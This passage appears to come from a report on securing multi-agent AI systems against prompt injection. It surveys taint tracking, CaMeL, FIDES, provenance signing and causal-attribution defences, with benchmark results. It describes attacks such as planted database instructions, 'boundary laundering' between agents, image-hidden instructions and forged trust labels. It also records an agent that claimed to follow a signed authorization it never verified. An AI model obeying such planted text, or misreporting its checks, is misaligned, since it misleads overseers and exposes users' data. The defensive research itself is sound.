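The investigation captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR caught several errors by these agents and expects that others remain.

### The signatures of 13 July

At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. A different agent thought a message might be a deliberate forgery. It reasoned: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

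At 07:33 CDA23, an agent that was coordinating others that day, posted a public key. It also announced in a signed message that, because of the spoofing, future orders to go ahead would need a signature. METR believes CDA23 wanted agents to be able to prove who had ordered the others to proceed, wait or stop, but has not located the agent's own reasoning.

METR identified at least 19 agents that posted public keys for signing messages, all within about two hours and twenty minutes, and counted 429 signed messages by the end of the day. CDA23 signed 90 of them, and the five most active signers produced 61%. Three agents signed only one message each. Signed messages made up less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages, but most of those were sent before signing began. At least one other agent reserved its key for important orders and acknowledgements.

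No outside authority linked keys to agents, so whoever first posted a key under a name could claim that name. Later signatures proved only that the same keyholder was writing. The scheme could still have prevented an accident like that morning's.

Signing messages worked only if readers checked the signatures. One agent verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones, announced the result and held off as requested. But any agent that relied on this announcement was again trusting typed text. Another agent considered verifying a signature, noted that the message appeared to come from an agent called FreshX, and seems to have acted without checking. It then reported that it had followed a signed authorization, although it had relied on the signature's appearance, as a reader might rely on a typed name.

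## Tests of systems that track where text came from

On the message board at OpenAI, each agent had to decide whether to check a signature, and at least one acted without checking. Software outside the model can apply the same rule every time, however persuasive the text is. Several research systems use such software to record where an agent's text came from and to restrict what the agent can do after it reads text from untrusted sources.

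### The taint rule

Taint tracking means marking data from untrusted sources and carrying the mark to everything derived from it. The idea is much older than language models: *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on such labels from 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In simplified form, their rule is

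label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …

The join, written ⊔, combines two labels into one that is at least as restrictive as either. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", an output counts as trusted only when every input does. A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written a text. The join is then the combined list, so a note based on the user's words and a website's gets the label {user, website}.

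Software can't reliably tell which part of a model's context led to a given sentence, so Costa and colleagues give the model's output the combined label of everything it read. In the upload project, the rule would work like this:

| Event | Label |
|---|---|
| The user gives B its task | B's context is trusted |
| B fetches the web page about uploads | B's context becomes untrusted |
| B writes the request about the timeout | Untrusted, because B has already read the page |
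| B copies the advice about compression | Untrusted |
| The test program adds its result | Trusted, if the user trusts the program |
| A prints the file | Untrusted if the harness kept the file's label, otherwise whatever the harness assumes about terminal output |

Even a paraphrase of the stranger's advice gets the mark, because B wrote it after reading the page. But B's own request for a longer timeout gets the same mark, even if the page didn't influence it.

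Agents that share files can lose the label that records where text came from when one of them prints a file. In the formal model by Costa and colleagues, stored data keeps its label, and a tool's output inherits the labels of everything the tool may have read. A plain text file has no place for a label. The harness could keep a separate list of labels for the project's files, but the list would be wrong if a script outside the harness changed a file, and missing if an agent worked on a copy on another machine. With only one label per file, a test result would also be marked untrusted if it shared a file with untrusted text. To avoid that, the harness would have to record the source of each line when it is written.

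### How the marks accumulate

Once an agent has read one untrusted result, everything it writes afterwards is marked untrusted too, because the result stays in its context. If each tool output has an independent 5% chance of containing untrusted text, the chance that the context is still trusted is 36% after 20 outputs (0.95²⁰) and 5% after 60. The marks also spread through files. After A prints the notes, every file that A edits becomes untrusted, and so does the context of any agent that opens one. In a busy project with web access, nearly everything would soon be marked, so the mark would no longer help anyone tell the stranger's sentence from a colleague's.

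Labels can block an agent's work only when a policy relies on them, such as one that requires a trusted context for payments and other consequential actions. When Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks it finished fell from 93% to 20%, even without an attack.

Developers can slow the accumulation of labels by giving a job to an agent with a fresh context. They can also try to find the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, so that it carries only their labels. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, instead keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that decides what to do.

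### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors built CaMeL on an idea that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. One model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads untrusted text but can't act. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the project notes and send the summary to the project's lead developer. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

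1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that reads the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to the lead developer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the file and stores the text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the text and returns a summary. It has no tools, so an instruction in the notes can spoil the summary but can't run a command.
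4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values in the call came from. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

The stranger's advice might end up in the summary, but nothing in the notes can add a step to the program. Untrusted text can still change the values the program handles, so the policy in the fourth step has to stop an attacker who alters a recipient's address. Untrusted text can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

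Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retested it on most of AgentDojo and found that no attacks succeeded, compared with about 16% against undefended agents. But with CaMeL, the share of ordinary tasks finished fell from 57.6% to 38.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemini, the average task under attack took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

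Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL rather than propose a rival defence as He and colleagues did, found a similar drop in performance. They ran CaMeL in every agent of a team on a benchmark about industrial equipment. The share of tasks finished fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. More capable models therefore seem to lose less performance under the restrictions.

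Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it had seen any tool output. To help it write code that could process this output, the researchers added the exact output format to each tool's description. This is fairly easy for a calendar or a database, but a terminal can return almost anything. The program also can't add a step if a result shows that the task needs one. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The agent in charge could carry on with the wrong data because it had written its program in advance.

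Agent A's task suits this design especially poorly because nobody knows before the test runs whether the repair will need a longer timeout, a missing package or a code change.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after receiving the previous step's result. FIDES hides a piece of tool output only if it would make the context untrusted. The planning model receives a variable name in place of the hidden text and can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. For example, an email's date might stay visible while a variable replaces its body.

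If the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can query an isolated model and specify the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model first returns whether there is a request, and the planning model receives only that answer. The isolated model then extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which is passed to the calendar tool without the planning model seeing its contents. A stranger could still cause a false calendar entry, but couldn't make the agent send a payment instead.

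The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the shares of tasks finished when there was no attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES restores some of the performance lost to the policies, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the travel figure rose from 41% to 68%.

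The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent, 21 on FIDES without policies and none on FIDES with policies. The benchmark's checker counted three successes against FIDES with policies, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. They labelled as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark plants attacks. A real operator has no list of the fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted would get past the policies. The version they tested left out the restricted answer types, so the results don't show how well those work.

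An agent can also act without a good reason even when the labels are correct. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the untrusted payment description. FIDES allowed the change because the agent had read only trusted data.

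### When one protected agent instructs another

Both systems treat the user's request as trustworthy, but in a team of agents, the "user" of one agent is often another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database of applicants contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

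The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to a third agent that handled notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent had handled as untrusted data reached the next one as a trusted instruction. This also happened when an orchestrator turned a file's fake error message into an instruction to run the file.

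The researchers also prove that in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some user request will make an agent's plan depend on untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents can be asked to call any of their tools and pass the results on. It does not show how often an attacker could exploit this weakness.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call from one agent to another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on tool output, and the variables keep their labels when they move between agents. The orchestrator would therefore tell the notification agent to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and pass the summary separately. The researchers made 949 attack attempts per model and setting:

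| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more of the 4,745 attacks. But the benchmark reuses attack goals written for single agents, so an attacker who knew how the orchestrator composed its messages might have succeeded more often against the separately protected agents. On the industrial benchmark, multi-CaMeL completed only 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than CaMeL in each agent.

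A known flaw in the interpreter can make it miss a dependency when untrusted data decides whether a line of the program runs, instead of supplying a value in that line. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter tracks every dependency.

It also covers only hierarchies, in which each agent takes orders from one parent. A and B are peers that share a file, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave peer messages and shared storage to future work. They do suggest that information should never become more trusted just by crossing from one agent to another, a principle that could extend to these cases. If a system applied it strictly, B's request would reach A as data that A's planning model can't read. That would keep out the advice about compression, but it would also keep out the request for a longer timeout unless A's program already had a step for handling such requests.

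### Signed records of where text came from

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) address the related problem of protecting a label while agents relay text to each other. Their method, decode-time provenance binding, works in the software layer that carries MCP tool calls. When a tool returns text, this layer records the text, the tool, the trust label and the earlier results that went into the call, then signs the record with a secret key that the agents never have.

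This signature protects a record that agent B didn't write, whereas a signature by B would prove only that B had sent a note. The layer also keeps a list of the untrusted results that have entered each agent's context. If one agent messages another through the layer, the second agent's list grows accordingly. Before a critical action, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, the layer checks the records for the values in the call and the calling agent's list.

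To test the method, the researchers hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. A tool decoded the image, and one agent relayed the resulting text to others. The researchers tried 24 versions, varying the hiding place and the wording. All of them worked against an undefended system, and 15 got past a keyword scanner. The new method and a simple taint tracker each blocked all 24. Neither defence examines the wording, so the versions mostly test the same rule repeatedly. The result shows that the software works as designed, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would fare against attackers looking for a way around it.

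The tests that attacked the labels are more informative. In one, a hijacked agent requested permission to export secrets and attached a genuine "trusted" record from a harmless tool, leaving out the untrusted text that had prompted the request. Checking only the signature would have allowed this, but the layer's own list blocked it. In another, a relaying agent forged a "trusted" label for a checker on a different machine. That checker couldn't see the list, so only the signature exposed the forgery. The method therefore needs both the list and the signature. Labels also stayed intact through ten honest relays, and signing and checking took about 17 millionths of a second per critical call.

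The researchers tested the method on only three legitimate tasks, and it blocked one, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. After they added a way to approve a single value and log the approval, all three tasks went through.

The method initially labels text as untrusted only if it comes from a listed decoding tool, such as one that reads text in images, or depends on an earlier untrusted result. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, the attack succeeded. The web page that B fetched would likewise start out as trusted unless the operator had listed the web tool.

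An agent can also lose the mark by paraphrasing untrusted text and sending it by a route that the layer doesn't control. A project folder that agents write to from a terminal could easily be such a route. Yocam and colleagues suggest marking everything an agent writes once its context is untrusted, which would close this gap but bring back the accumulation problem. The method also protects actions but not prose, so a planted instruction can still distort a summary that a person or another agent relies on.

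### Asking what caused an action

A causal test doesn't follow labels. It checks whether the agent would still take an action if the tool output couldn't steer it. In AttriGuard, the system that He and colleagues built, the quantity of interest is the control effect of the tool output on a proposed tool call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model proposes the call after reading the original tool output, and p₀(c) is the probability that it proposes the same call after reading a version that keeps the facts but can no longer steer the model. If rewriting the output cuts the probability from 90% to 0.9%, the effect is log 100, or about 4.6. If the probability hardly changes, the effect is near zero.

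Companies that offer closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model a second time, and the harness blocks any tool call that has no equivalent in the second run. The second run has the same history of actions, but another model has rewritten the tool output. The rewriting model turns structured data into sentences and commands into reports of what the text recommends. A stricter setting also weakens arguments that some action is necessary. After the rewrite, an error message that names a missing package should still give the agent a reason to install it.

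No fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded in the main comparison. The agent finished 67.4% of ordinary tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than without a defence, and 54.4% with Llama 3.3 70B, slightly fewer than without one. With Gemini, the average task under attack took 32 seconds, about three times as long as without a defence. The researchers then let software revise its attacks up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama (6.6% and 9.8%). The other defences in the same test, which did not include CaMeL, failed in 25% to 82% of cases.

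Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, run a similar test each time a tool returns something. They combine two versions of the user's message with two versions of the tool output, which makes four trial runs in which the harness doesn't carry out any action. One version of the message is the user's real request, and the other is a fixed question about whether the tool output tries to direct the agent. One version of the output is the original, and in the other the software has cut out the passages that the fixed question exposed. The main score is

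S = P(action | request, original output) − P(action | request, cleaned output)

With one run per version, each probability is either 0 or 1. A score of 1 means the agent proposed the action after reading the original output but not after the cleaned one. If the runs with the fixed question support the same conclusion, AgentSentry raises an alarm and lets the agent continue from the cleaned output. It also looks for trends over the last three tool results, because an instruction may take effect several steps after the agent reads it.

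In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry, and the agents finished 76.1% of the user's tasks under attack. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks. When Zhang and colleagues retested AttriGuard on GPT-4o, it intervened wrongly in 25.8% of harmless tasks and let through 4.2% of attacks on average. Its designers had reported that it let through 0% on other models. The two teams also used somewhat different attacks and test cases. Each team found its own system best, so AgentSentry's figures need an outside check too.

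Causal tests have a more basic limit, because they measure whether an action depends on the tool output, not whether the output's author had any authority. If A follows a genuine request that it could not have anticipated, its action depends on the notes just as much as if the request had been planted. B's request for a longer timeout would probably be allowed, since the failed test also suggests that five seconds is too short. But if B asked A to leave a file alone for an hour, nothing else in A's context would support the request, and a causal test might treat it as an attack. Causal tests could also miss an attack that uses a false but relevant claim. If a web page claimed that a package had moved to a new address, the claim might remain after the rewriting and lead A to install the attacker's version.

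### Safer messages between agents

Developers can make messages between agents safer without a complete tracking system. As a first step, they can stop passing requests through shared text files and have the harness deliver them under its own label, as Claude Code does. The label should show the sender's name and whether the sender had read untrusted text before writing the message.

The harness can also replace free text with typed fields. Suppose B can request a change to one of two settings, the upload timeout or the number of retries, and must give a whole number from 1 to 60. That allows 120 requests, which is less than seven bits of information. A stranger who completely controlled B could still choose a bad number, but couldn't get A to turn off compression or run a command, because no field allows it. If the developers added a free-text field for B's reasons, they would have to keep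 it away from the model that decides what A does. But with only typed fields, B can't report a problem that nobody foresaw.

Agents on different machines also need a way to authenticate each other, because the receiving harness can't look up the sender's records. Yocam and colleagues recommend a shared secret key or a public-key signature. The signature should cover both the message and its trust label, because otherwise a malicious relay could remove the label and leave the message intact.

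Permission limits reduce the damage when these defenses fail. *CARI* (2026) lists two such systems. Progent lets developers program limits on an agent's use of tools, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. In the upload project, B could have access to the web but no terminal and no permission to edit the program, while A could edit the program but not browse. These limits achieve little if A carries out whatever B asks in free text, because a hijacked B can then use A's permissions.

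### When the work depends on what the agent reads

One objection to these systems is that useful agents have to act on what they read, so preventing this also stops much of their work. The test results partly support this. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. Costa and colleagues judged that about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks can't be planned without seeing the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. They removed tasks from their test if the user had left a decision entirely to text that an attacker could change, such as a to-do list.

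Still, an agent can often use a text without letting the text determine which actions it takes. If a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, the request already determines the action, and the user's records can supply the recipient. Only the amount has to come from the bill, and a policy can cap it. When the text does have to affect which action the agent takes, a short list can sometimes limit the options, as in the meeting example.

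Repairing software often doesn't fit either pattern, because an agent can learn from an error message that it needs to take a step nobody listed in advance. For this kind of work, restricting what the agent can affect makes more sense than restricting what it can do next. The travel tasks in the FIDES tests support this approach. The policies for those tasks let the agent use many tools even when its context was untrusted, provided it didn't leak private data, and the ordinary agent finished as many tasks with the policies as without them.

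Agent A could likewise edit and test a copy of the program in a sandbox with no passwords or network connection, regardless of what it had read before. The harness would apply its strict check only when A tried to move its changes into the real project. The user could then see that the timeout change came from B and the compression change from a web page, and could approve the first and reject the second. A harmful edit that looked reasonable could still get past the user, but the user would make one decision with the sources in view instead of approving every command.
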